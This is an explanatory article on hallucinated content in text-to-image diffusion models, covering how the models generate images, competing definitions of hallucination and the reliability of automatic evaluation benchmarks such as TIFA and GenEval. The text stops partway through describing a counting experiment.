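# Hallucinated content in text-to-image diffusion models and feature-level methods for reducing it

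## How does a text-to-image diffusion model turn a prompt into a picture?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a machine-learning system that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt, by starting with random noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen are familiar examples. The pictures can be very good, but they can also be wrong in odd ways. A request for a bowl of apples may produce an empty bowl, apples with a knife that wasn't in the prompt, or a hand with six fingers reaching for the fruit.

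Researchers have called all of these errors "hallucinations." Some now try to correct them inside the model by finding internal signals that accompany the unwanted content and reducing those signals while the picture is still forming. They often find the signals with the help of a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. Understanding this work requires knowing how the model turns a prompt into a picture and where in that process such signals occur.

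### Learning to remove noise

Training starts by ruining good images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that later systems adapted. Take a clean image x₀, written as a long list of pixel values, and an equally long list ε of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The noisy image at step t is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises, on a schedule the designers choose in advance. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. With their constants, the image has a weight of about 0.95 at step 100, 0.28 at step 500 and 0.006 at step 1,000, by which point the apples are indistinguishable from static. This is called the forward process, and it involves no learning.

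The model learns the reverse process, which removes the noise. A neural network, written ε_θ, takes the noisy image and the step number and estimates the noise that was added. Training picks an image, a step and some noise at random, measures the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce that difference.

Estimating noise may seem an odd way to learn about apples. But the formula above has only two unknowns, so an estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean image:

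x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε_θ) / √aₜ

*A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) explains that a network that gets better at predicting the noise therefore gets better at predicting the clean image. How large an image error a given noise error produces depends on the step. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, the error in the clean image is about 3.4 times as large as the error in the noise at step 500, and about 160 times as large at step 1,000. Near pure noise, the network has very little information about the image, and squared error favours the average of the possible answers, so its estimate is a blur of many pictures.

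### Running the process backwards

Generation begins at the noisy end. The computer draws a complete field of random noise, and the number that sets its random-number generator is the seed. It then repeats one update, from the last step down to the first:

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ / √(1 − aₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ · z

Here βₜ is the variance of the noise that step t of the forward process adds, and σₜ · z is a small amount of fresh noise. Each step subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds the fresh noise, except the final step, which adds none. The same seed, prompt and settings give the same picture. Experimenters rely on this to change one thing inside the model and attribute the difference in the picture to that change.

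Much of the literature describes the same procedure in terms of the score. The score is the gradient of the log density, ∇ log pₜ(x), where pₜ is the probability distribution of noisy images at step t. It is an arrow attached to every possible image, and it points in the direction in which a small change would raise the log probability fastest. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, give its relation to the predicted noise, which in the notation used here reads

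ε_θ(xₜ, t) ≈ −√(1 − aₜ) · ∇ log pₜ(xₜ)

So the predicted noise is the score with its sign flipped and its length rescaled. It points away from plausible images, and subtracting it moves the picture towards them.

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed that once the designers have fixed the noise schedule, the reverse process depends on the data only through the score. If an unguided model draws something its training images rule out, the likely causes are therefore an inaccurate score or steps too coarse to follow it. Song and colleagues also derived a version of the reverse process that adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the picture. This version also allows the sampler to take much longer steps.

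### One prompt, from text to pixels

Suppose the prompt is "a bowl of apples" and the model is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older system that interpretability researchers still use often. The prompt first goes to a text encoder, a language network that was trained separately. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are roughly words, and returns a vector of 768 numbers for each. The vector for "apples" also contains some information about the words before it.

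Latent diffusion models remove noise from a compressed version of the image rather than from its pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, 2021) observed that most of the information in a digital image is detail that people can barely perceive, and that diffusion models used a great deal of computation on it. They therefore trained a separate compressor first. Its encoder shrinks an image to a small grid, the latent image, and its decoder turns the grid back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 × 64 positions with four numbers at each, which is 48 times fewer numbers. The equations above stay the same, with the latent image in place of x.

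The prompt reaches the latent image through cross-attention, a type of layer that recurs throughout the denoising network:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Every image position supplies a query (a row of Q), and every token supplies a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The length of a query is d. The layer compares each query with all the keys, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, and gives the position a weighted average of the values. A position near the bottom of the picture might put most of its weight on "bowl" and one above it on "apples". A word's weights across all positions form a map, which often matches where the object appears in the image. In an example from *A-STAR* (2023), the maps for "cat" and "bird" cover the cat and the bird in the image.

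The network runs again at every denoising step, with the same text vectors and a slightly cleaner latent image. Coarse structure settles before detail, so the position of the bowl is fixed well before the shine on the apples. After the last step, the decoder produces the pixels in a single pass. The decoder doesn't receive the prompt, and a stray knife beside the bowl almost certainly comes from the denoising steps.

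### Classifier-free guidance

A model that works exactly as described tends to follow its prompt rather loosely. Nearly all practical systems therefore exaggerate the prompt's influence, using the method that Ho and Salimans introduced. During training, the caption is sometimes swapped at random for an empty one, so that a single network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without. During generation the network runs twice per step, and the sampler combines the two predictions. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) writes the combination as

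ε̃ = ε(∅) + s · (ε(y) − ε(∅))

where y is the prompt, ∅ is the empty caption and s is the guidance scale. The bracket isolates the difference that the prompt makes. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the result is the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1 the sampler overshoots, moving further towards "a bowl of apples" and away from pictures in general. Stable Diffusion users commonly set s to about 7.5. (Ho and Salimans write the same thing as (1 + w) · ε(y) − w · ε(∅), so their w is s − 1, and a reader comparing settings across papers has to check which convention is in force.)

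Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual images but makes the set of them less varied. Guidance also matters for any discussion of errors because, when the guidance scale s is above 1, the sampler approximates a sharpened version of the image distribution that the network learned from its captions. Ho and Salimans acknowledge that the combined prediction need not be the exact score of any distribution.

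### U-Nets, transformers and the number of steps

Most denoising networks use one of two designs. One is the U-Net, which Ho and colleagues used and Stable Diffusion inherited. It reduces the image's resolution layer by layer and then restores it to full size, with shortcuts that carry detail from the first half of the network to the second. SDXL, the successor to the early Stable Diffusion models, kept the U-Net but made it three times larger and added a second text encoder (Podell, English and colleagues, *SDXL*, 2023).

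Unlike a U-Net, a diffusion transformer processes the latent image at a single resolution. It cuts the latent image into patches and treats each patch as a token, much as a language model treats words. *DiTailed* (2026) describes a general move from U-Nets to transformers, including a variant (MM-DiT) that processes image and text tokens jointly. The newer networks may therefore lack the separate cross-attention layers that some methods for editing a model's internals rely on.

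The same change introduced flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. In its common form, rectified flow, the noisy image lies on a straight line between the clean image and the noise. The network predicts the direction along that line, and a straight path takes fewer steps to follow than a curved one.

The number of denoising steps varies widely, from the 1,000 used by Ho and colleagues to far fewer with faster samplers. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used such samplers at settings such as 25 and 100 steps. Developers can also train a fast model to imitate a slow one, which is how SDXL-Turbo produces a picture in one to four steps. An experimenter can intervene at dozens of points in a many-step model but at only one in a one-step model. With many steps, though, later ones can still change what an early intervention did.

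### Activations, and what it means to edit one

Each layer of the denoising network produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each image position. An activation is identified by its layer, image position and denoising step.

In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) recorded activations at the narrowest point of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net, where the image has shrunk to 8 × 8 positions with 1,280 numbers at each. A run of 50 steps produces 3,200 such vectors from this one layer, and guidance doubles the total because the network runs both with and without the prompt. Yeung and colleagues kept the prompted half and sampled every tenth step. A simple linear formula applied to the activations at one recorded step accounted for about two thirds of the variance at the next, so the vectors are far from independent.

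To edit an activation, the experimenter pauses the computation at a chosen layer, changes the vector, and lets the rest of the network run on the altered version. The edit can rescale the vector, replace it with zero, or add a multiple of a chosen direction, h → h + c · v. The model's weights do not change, so the edit does not affect the next run unless the experimenter repeats it. Within a run, the edit changes the noise prediction, which changes the latent image and therefore every activation from then on. An edit at one position also affects other positions, because other layers mix information across the image.

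The choice of site also matters, and the best one may depend on the prompt. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that can intervene in the text encoder, the U-Net, the latent image or the decoder. In one demonstration, the researchers trained edits to add spectacles to SDXL-Turbo's pictures. The edit worked in the first half of the U-Net for a prompt about the cartoon lion Simba, but worked best in the second half for one about Jack Sparrow. The demonstration covers only a couple of pictures, too few to establish a rule.

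### Which generators of 2026 work this way

Most widely used open-weight image models are diffusion models, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*. According to the titles of their papers, FLUX.1 Kontext uses flow matching in latent space (cited in *i1*, 2026), and Z-Image is a diffusion transformer (cited in *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?*, 2026). Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) describes its commercial system as a latent diffusion model. Chopra and Chopra (2026), in *Pyramid-JiT*, released a diffusion transformer that works directly on pixels rather than on a compressed latent image.

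The main alternative to diffusion is autoregressive generation, which produces a picture token by token, as a language model writes a sentence. Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image, whose weights became public in November 2026, works this way. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive and contrasted it with the company's earlier DALL·E, a diffusion model. However, OpenAI also published a sample prompt for the GPT-4o generator that requests a whiteboard diagram running from tokens through a transformer and then "diffusion" to pixels, which suggests but does not confirm that the generator is a hybrid. *Qwen-Image-HD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly combines the two approaches, using diffusion to produce a large image one tile at a time. *Jeveration* (Wang, 2026) instead predicts the whole image in one pass.

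Outsiders do not know how the best-known products turn a prompt into a picture. OpenAI declined to say whether ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, uses diffusion, tokens or a mixture, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* does not describe the architecture. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) states only that Nano Banana Pro builds on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to that model's card. Researchers outside these companies do not have the weights, so they cannot read or edit activations in these generators and have to study internal features in open models such as Stable Diffusion, SDXL and FLUX.

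## What counts as a hallucination in a generated image?

Before researchers can look inside an open model for the source of its hallucinations, they have to decide which pictures contain one. They don't agree about this. Consider four cases:

- The prompt is "a bowl of apples", and the bowl also holds an orange.
- The prompt is "a doctor", and the picture shows a man.
- The prompt is "a hand", and the hand has six fingers.
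- The prompt is "a man and a dog", and there is no dog.

Each of these is a hallucination under at least one published definition, and none is a hallucination under all of them.

### The word before text-to-image models

In computer vision, hallucination was originally a goal. *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) describes a program that enlarged tiny pictures of faces, in some cases from 12 × 16 pixels to 96 × 128, using photographs of other people to fill in the missing detail. Baker and Kanade wrote that the additional pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated," and acknowledged that the process added no new information.

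Researchers in the same field, super-resolution, now use "hallucination" for a defect. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the loss or alteration of something in the original image, or the addition of something the original does not support. Researchers can apply this definition because they shrink a real photograph, let a model enlarge it again, and compare the result with the original. A text prompt has no original image to compare against. Many different pictures would be correct for "a bowl of apples", and much of the disagreement about text-to-image models follows from that.

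Even with an original image for comparison, researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. According to *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025), some medical-imaging researchers count only tissue that a model adds, while others also count structures that it removes. Researchers who work on text prompts disagree in the same way.

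### Comparing the picture with the prompt

Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, reserve the word for what a model adds beyond the prompt. They distinguish three kinds and give a formal condition for each:

- *Object hallucination.* The prompt specifies a set of objects O, and the image contains a non-empty set of objects O′ with O′ ∩ O = ∅, meaning that the two sets have no member in common. The orange is an example, and so is a rider who appears when the prompt is "a horse".
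- *Attribute hallucination.* The prompt names an object without giving it any attributes, and the image shows an attribute that the prompt does not imply. Kasaei and Rohban's examples include a male doctor in a white coat and a wedding cake that is always tall, tiered and white.
- *Relation hallucination.* The prompt names two objects without relating them, and the image shows a relation that the prompt does not entail. For "a man and a dog", the man may always have the dog on a leash.

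If a prompt asks for a dog and the image lacks one, Kasaei and Rohban count this as an alignment error, a failure to follow the prompt, rather than a hallucination. They argue that alignment scores give only a lower bound on performance, because they measure whether the requested things are present, and that evaluating hallucination gives an upper bound.

"Bound" is a loose word here, since neither score limits the value of the other. The idea can be made more exact. Let R be the content that the prompt requires, A the larger set of content that it allows, and C the content of the picture. A faithful picture satisfies

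R ⊆ C ⊆ A

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Alignment scores test the left half and hallucination scores the right. An empty bowl fails on the left, and the bowl with the orange fails on the right.

Deciding what belongs to A is difficult because many descriptions imply objects without naming them. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) gives the example of "a monkey cutting a cake", which implies something to cut with. Kasaei and Rohban exempt implied attributes and relations but not implied objects, so their definition, read literally, makes the monkey's knife a hallucination. They could exempt implied objects too, but someone would then have to decide what a prompt implies, and people disagree about that. *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Qin, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that models given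 a prompt for a table tended to add chairs and cutlery, and that human raters could not reach a consensus on which additions were acceptable.

Qin and colleagues use a broader definition, under which any inconsistency between the image and the prompt is a hallucination, whether something is extra or missing. They penalize missing objects more heavily than extra ones. On their seven-point scale, an image whose only fault is an object the prompt didn't mention scores 6, while an image with missing objects scores 2 or 3.

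Other researchers don't count additions as hallucinations. *InfiHall-Bench* (Qiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as content that contradicts or omits a requirement stated explicitly in the prompt. The missing dog counts under this definition, but the orange doesn't, because the prompt didn't rule out oranges. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (Betti, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) considers only missing objects, which suits its aim of predicting partway through generation whether an image will be incomplete.

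All these definitions depend on what the prompt means, so the sets R and A can't be built just by listing its nouns. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a picture that Google's Gemini produced from the prompt "The coach is as fierce as a tiger," in which a tiger appears on the team's emblem and banner. If O contains every object the prompt mentions, the tiger doesn't count as a hallucination, and an evaluator using the same list would mark down a picture without one. Huang and colleagues call the model's error over-realization, and they also found it with negated objects, things a character only imagines, and objects hidden from view. All eight systems they tested made this error, on 41% to 73% of the images, although most of the prompts had already caused a model to fail.

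### Comparing the picture with the training data

A different group of definitions ignores the prompt altogether. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, were studying how models blend neighbouring groups of training images, and some of their models took no prompt at all. They write q(x) for the probability density of an image x under the real data distribution, and define the set of hallucinations as

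H_ε(q) = {x : q(x) < ε}

with ε equal to zero or vanishingly small. In other words, a hallucination is a picture that the process behind the training data would essentially never produce. (It's not enough for the picture to be new, since nearly every generated image is.) One of their datasets consisted of small pictures in which a triangle, a square and a pentagon each appeared at most once. A model trained on it sometimes drew the same shape twice.

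Under this definition, the orange, the male doctor and the man without a dog are not hallucinations, because photographs like them are common. The six-fingered hand is a hallucination if the data distribution contains no such hands.

Taken literally, the definition is too broad, because random static also has a density near zero and hardly anyone would call it a hallucination. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) add a condition that would exclude static. Their "structural hallucinations" match the statistical properties of the training data but break its underlying rules. They say that no formal definition exists and that identifying these errors depends strictly on human perception.

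That is a little too pessimistic, because Fu and colleagues do have a formal definition for one kind of rule, the number of objects. For each category c, the experimenters fix a set S_c of permitted counts, and every training image respects it. A generated image is a "counting hallucination" if it is clear enough to count and either

- the number of objects in some category c falls outside S_c, or
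- the image contains no objects at all.

For a dataset of hand photographs, any generated hand without exactly five fingers is a hallucination. Another dataset shows mugs, apples and clocks on a table, never more than one of each, so a generated picture with two apples is a hallucination. An ordinary bowl of apples would also count as one, because the definition depends on what the training set contains, regardless of whether the picture is sensible.

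"Structural hallucination" also has an earlier meaning. *Tackling Structural Hallucination in Image Translation with Local Diffusion* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used the term for inaccurate reconstructions of a real input. In that paper, a model trained on healthy brains converted one type of brain scan into another and could turn a tumour into healthy tissue. The resulting image is consistent with the training data, but it is wrong because the patient has a tumour.

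### Who knows q(x)?

Aithal and colleagues could say which shapes lay outside the data distribution because they had designed it. Nobody can do this for a model trained on images from across the web. Those images may well include cartoons, manipulated photographs, people born with six fingers and the mistakes of earlier image generators. If even a few six-fingered hands belong to the distribution, q(x) may be above zero for the hand in the example, and this familiar error would then not count as a hallucination with ε = 0.

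Raising ε would bring it back under the definition, along with many rare but legitimate pictures. ε also has no natural value, because a density depends on the units of measurement. Changing the pixel scale from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies every density by 255ⁿ, where n is the number of values in the image. The choice of ε hardly matters in the toy experiments, because the gap between possible and impossible pictures is so large.

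In practice, researchers who study hands in web-scale models rely on the rule that hands have five fingers. This rule comes from knowledge of the world, and the training data may contain exceptions to it.

### Comparing the picture with the facts

*Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering* (Lim, Choi and Shim, 2024) counts an image as hallucinated only when it fails to depict factual information, including facts that the prompt never mentions. If the prompt names a molecule, for example, the image should show the right number of hydrogen atoms. The paper's 200 prompts come from science and history textbooks, and most are paired with the book's own figure as a correct example. This figure serves as a reference, much like the original image that super-resolution researchers have. A six-fingered hand is a hallucination by this standard. Leaving out a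 dog normally isn't, but it would be if the prompt were about Laika's flight aboard Sputnik 2.

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) combines the two standards. It counts an inconsistency with the input as a faithfulness hallucination and an inconsistency with established world knowledge as a factuality hallucination. This definition includes the dog and the sixth finger but not the male doctor, because it limits attribute errors to attributes that the prompt explicitly specified.

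### Four pictures, eight verdicts

The table applies each definition to the four pictures. Some entries are judgement calls because most of these researchers did not discuss these exact cases.

| Definition | Extra orange | Man for "a doctor" | Six-fingered hand | Missing dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content beyond the prompt (Kasaei and Rohban) | Yes | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Any mismatch with the prompt (Qin and colleagues) | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
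| Failure to meet an explicit requirement (Qiao and colleagues) | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Missing object (Betti and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Outside the data distribution (Aithal and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, if the data contain none | No |
| Broken structural rule (Sobieski and colleagues; Fu and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Factual error (Lim and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | No |
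| Conflict with prompt or facts (Chen and colleagues) | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose an engineer adjusts a model to draw fewer objects, and it stops adding unrequested oranges but also leaves out a few requested dogs. Kasaei and Rohban would count fewer hallucinations than before, while Qiao and colleagues would count more. A claim that a method "halves hallucinations" is therefore uninformative until the reader knows which definition was used.

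### Can a single picture of a doctor be a hallucination?

The male doctor is the weakest candidate for a hallucination in the table. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that any description of reasonable length omits a great deal of visual information, such as the lighting, the texture of a carpet or the camera angle. A picture has to include these details anyway. If the doctor's face is visible, it will usually look like a man's or a woman's, and on a literal reading of Kasaei and Rohban's attribute condition, either would count as a hallucination. Almost every portrait would then contain a hallucination, so counting them would be no use for evaluating the model.

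Kasaei and Rohban write that a prompt may "consistently" produce a man and that a cake may "always" be white, so they are probably objecting to repetition, which is a property of many pictures. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) compares six image models on hospital professions. Five of them, including SDXL, drew surgeons as men 92% to 100% of the time, while FLUX leaned towards women. The same picture of a male surgeon would therefore match SDXL's usual output and go against FLUX's, and nobody could tell which from the picture alone.

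The natural quantity to measure is therefore a skew across many images:

skew(a) = Pr(a | prompt) − r(a)

Here Pr(a | prompt) is the share of the model's images that show attribute a, and r(a) is the share that ought to show it. The researcher has to choose a standard for r(a), because the images can't determine it. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, and face-analysis software classified 76.4% of them as male. They compared the results with both an even split and the US workforce. For scientists, 82% to 99% of the images showed men, well above both half and the 52% of the workforce that is male. For pilots, the three older models showed men in 80% to 88% of images, which is far above half but below the 91% in the actual workforce, so these models overrepresent men by the first standard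 and underrepresent them by the second.

The choice of target also affects how many images are needed. If the target is for half of surgeons to be men, a model that meets it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing ten men in ten independent images. If the target is the US workforce, in which 78% of surgeons are men, the chance is about 8%, so ten images of men are only weak evidence that the model misses the target. Gupta and Brown used 100 images for each occupation and model, which still leaves a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points.

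Hutchinson and colleagues similarly suggest judging systems by whether a vague prompt yields a set of pictures that covers its possible meanings, which they call "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out". As an alternative, they suggest keeping the picture as vague as the prompt, for instance by showing a stick figure or a person facing away, but few people who want a picture of a doctor would be satisfied with that.

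The orange is different because a picture of apples can leave it out. One image is enough to show that it's there and that nobody requested it. An image must include some relations but can omit others. A man and a dog must stand somewhere in relation to each other, so the dog's position is like the doctor's sex. The leash is like the orange because the picture can leave it out.

### When the user wants something impossible

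If the prompt is "a hand with six fingers", the correct picture breaks the usual rule of anatomy and may lie outside the data distribution. A picture with five fingers follows the rule and lies within the distribution, but it is wrong because it doesn't match the prompt.

The formula of Aithal and colleagues cannot detect a mismatch between an image and its prompt because it does not include the prompt. One could replace q(x) with q(x | y), the density of images that go with caption y. But q(x | y) equals q(x, y) / q(y), which is undefined when the caption has zero probability in the training distribution. This matters because new combinations are a large part of why people use these models. The training data may contain nothing like an avocado-shaped armchair, but an ordinary armchair would not satisfy a user who requests one.

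Lim and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only factually accurate prompts and explicitly excluding work that uses prompts designed to defy common sense. This suits textbook illustrations but leaves out much of what people do with image generators. Hutchinson and colleagues provide a better starting point by describing a scene as a small fragment of a real or imagined world. The prompt can change the rules of that world, and the ordinary rules apply wherever it doesn't. For example, if a prompt asks for a six-fingered hand, the sixth finger is correct but a seventh would be an error.

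### A working vocabulary

The following terms keep these cases apart.

- *Hallucination* is the umbrella word for content that has no basis in the prompt or in what the training data allow. Because so many researchers use it for missing objects, it also covers omissions. It needs a more specific label whenever a result depends on the kind.
- *Unrequested content* is an object, attribute or relation that the prompt neither states nor implies as part of the scene. The orange qualifies, and so does the tiger on the coach's banner. Where every picture has to settle an attribute one way or another, as with the doctor's sex, the evidence has to be a skew across many images against a stated reference.
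- An *omission* is a requested object, attribute or relation that is missing from the image.
- A *structural hallucination* is a plausible-looking image that breaks a rule which all the training data obey. For web-scale models, an everyday rule such as "hands have five fingers" has to stand in for one that nobody can check. A breach that the user requested doesn't count.
- A *factual error* is a conflict with established knowledge, whether or not the prompt mentions the fact. A six-fingered hand can be both a factual error and a structural hallucination.
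- The *hallucination rate* is the share of generated images that a judge, human or automatic, finds to contain a hallucination of a stated kind, for stated prompts and sampling settings. Two rates are comparable only if all of these match.

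## How is hallucination measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

Any hallucination rate depends on who or what judges the images. Human annotation is slow and expensive. To test one automatic method, Qin and colleagues had annotators score 12,000 images. Most researchers therefore use software, which also makes mistakes.

### Asking questions about the picture

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, turned the prompt into a quiz. For the prompt "a photo of three dogs", the procedure is:

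1. A language model, GPT-3, lists the elements of the prompt: "photo", "three" and "dogs".
2. It writes two questions about each element. For "three", these are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", the second with a choice of answers from 1 to 4.
3. Another language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the software discards any question on which the two models disagree.
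4. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and returns an answer, answers the remaining questions from the generated picture.

The score is the share of answers that match the expected ones:

score = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[answerᵢ = expectedᵢ]

A picture of two dogs would lose both counting questions but keep its marks for containing dogs.

To check the score, Hu and colleagues had people rate 800 images from 1 to 5 for how well they matched their prompts. The rank correlation between the score and these ratings was 0.60, where 1 would mean that both put the images in the same order. The correlation for CLIPScore, an older measure that compares a numerical summary of the prompt with one of the image, was 0.33. The best of the five vision-language models they tried gave the same answer as people on 84.5% of the questions. Even real photographs did not score perfectly on their own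 captions, partly because some captions were poor and partly because the model misread some photographs.

Lim and colleagues' benchmark, I-HallA, measures factual errors, so its questions have to go beyond the prompt. To create them, the researchers give GPT-4o the prompt with a correct textbook figure, and separately with a faulty generated picture, and ask it to explain what is right or wrong in each. Human reviewers edit the explanations, and GPT-4o turns them into five multiple-choice questions per prompt. GPT-4o later answers these questions about each picture being tested.

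On the science prompts, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 scored 0.66 and SDXL 0.40. The genuine textbook figures scored only 0.86, even though they are correct. Lim and colleagues also tried a stricter version, in which a picture passes only if all five answers are right, and just 52% of the science figures passed. Random errors across the five questions would produce roughly the same result (0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47). Used as a hallucination rate, the strict version would wrongly count almost half of a set of correct textbook figures as hallucinated.

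The published scores for the generators probably describe each model's worst pictures, because students generated ten images per prompt with each model and kept the one with the most pronounced hallucination. Lim and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.95 with human answers, but they calculated it from ten images, four of them genuine figures. A judge would do well on that test even if it could do little more than separate textbook figures from the worst generated pictures.

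### Detecting the requested objects

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, used an object detector instead. GenEval's 553 prompts come from simple templates, such as a photo of two named objects, or of one object to the left of another. The detector recognises 80 everyday categories and marks every object it finds with a confidence of at least 0.3. The software then checks what the prompt requested:

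- For presence, each requested category must appear.
- For number, the count must match. The confidence threshold rises to 0.9 here, because the detector otherwise reports too many doubtful objects.
- For position, the software compares the centres of the two objects' boxes.
- For colour, it cuts out the object, greys out the background, and has an image classifier choose among 11 colours.

An image passes GenEval only if every requested element is right. Ghosh and colleagues collected human judgements of 1,200 images to compare with GenEval's results. GenEval's result matched an annotator's judgement 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval's result matched theirs 91% of the time.

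So in 2023 the detector was almost as reliable as another human judge. It has become less reliable since, because the generators improved while the detector stayed the same. *RAISE* (2026), a method that revises a picture repeatedly until it fits the prompt, scored 0.94 overall and 100% on the two-object prompts. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to re-examine pictures that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 rated all three of the failed single-object pictures as correct. That is a very small sample, but there were similar disagreements about counting, position and colour. Once a model passes more than 90% of the time, a good part of the remaining "failures" may be the detector's mistakes. *EPIC* therefore relies mainly on GenEval 2, a successor that replaces the detector with questions to a vision-language model. *DynEval* (2026) argues more broadly that existing automatic evaluators often miss failures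 or score them inconsistently.

Scores also depend on chance, because a different seed gives a different picture. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one image per prompt, a GenEval 2 score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2 klein. Two FLUX.2 klein scores would then have to differ by almost 7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Generating four images per prompt halves the standard deviation.

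### Why these scores miss the orange

If the prompt is "a bowl of apples" and the picture also contains an orange, TIFA still gives the picture full marks. Every question it could generate from this prompt is about a bowl or apples, and the picture matches the expected answer to each one.

The score's questions come from the required content R, so two pictures that both contain everything in R get the same score, whatever else is in them. Removing every unrequested orange from a picture would leave its score unchanged, while also removing a few of the requested apples would lower it. Kasaei and Rohban make this objection to alignment scores in general but offer no measurements. I-HallA's questions cover more than the prompt, but their subject is still fixed before anyone sees the picture, so a stray orange beside a diagram of a molecule would go undetected.

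GenEval's detector may well find the orange, since bowls, apples and oranges are all among its 80 categories. But the orange doesn't affect the score, because it wasn't in the prompt.

The obvious remedy is an open-ended inventory: list everything in the picture first, and compare the list with the prompt afterwards. Researchers who study image captions, where the computer describes a photograph, have had such a measure since 2018. As Chen and colleagues explain, CHAIR takes the objects that a caption mentions and calculates what share of them the photograph lacks. The equivalent for a generated picture would be

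unrequested share = |Ĉ \ A| / |Ĉ|

where Ĉ is the set of objects that the software finds and Ĉ \ A is the part of it that the prompt doesn't allow. For the bowl, the apples and the orange, the unrequested share is one third. CHAIR also has a version that counts sentences with at least one invented object, and counting images in the same way would give a hallucination rate for unrequested objects.

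Qin and colleagues built something close to this inventory. Their software detects the main objects in a picture, cuts each one out, and has a vision-language model identify its colour, shape and texture. It works out spatial relations from the objects' positions and gets other relations from the vision-language model. The objects and relations form a network called a scene graph, which a language model then uses to answer questions about the prompt. The graph can also contain objects that aren't in the prompt.

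The approach worked much better for missing objects than for extra ones. Qin and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of real errors that the software finds with the share of its reports that are correct. With GPT-4 as the language model, F1 was 0.81 for missing objects and 0.45 for extra ones. With cheaper models, the score for extra objects fell to between 0.33 and 0.36. Software that found 45% of the extra objects and was right in 45% of its reports would have an F1 of 0.45. The extra-object score also excludes some unrequested content, because Qin and colleagues chose not to count a second dog as an error when the prompt requested one.

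One difficulty is that the table under the bowl may or may not belong to A. Another is that an inventory gives the software many chances to be wrong about each picture. If a detector has 80 categories and wrongly reports each of them in only 0.5% of images, and the mistakes are independent, then 1 − 0.995⁸⁰, or about 33%, of clean images will appear to contain at least one object that isn't there.

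### Counting mugs, shapes and fingers

For structural hallucinations, the most careful measurements come from Fu and colleagues, whose counting rule the previous section described. They avoided the problem of unknown training data by building the training sets themselves:

- *ToyShape* has 30,000 images of white triangles, squares and pentagons on a black background.
- *SimObject* has 30,000 computer-rendered images of mugs, apples and clocks on a wooden table.
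- *RealHand* has 5,050 photographs of hands, each showing five fingers.

No image in the first two sets shows two objects of the same category. Fu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on each set, had it generate as many images as the set contained, and counted the objects with specially trained software. They repeated this with three seeds and averaged the results.

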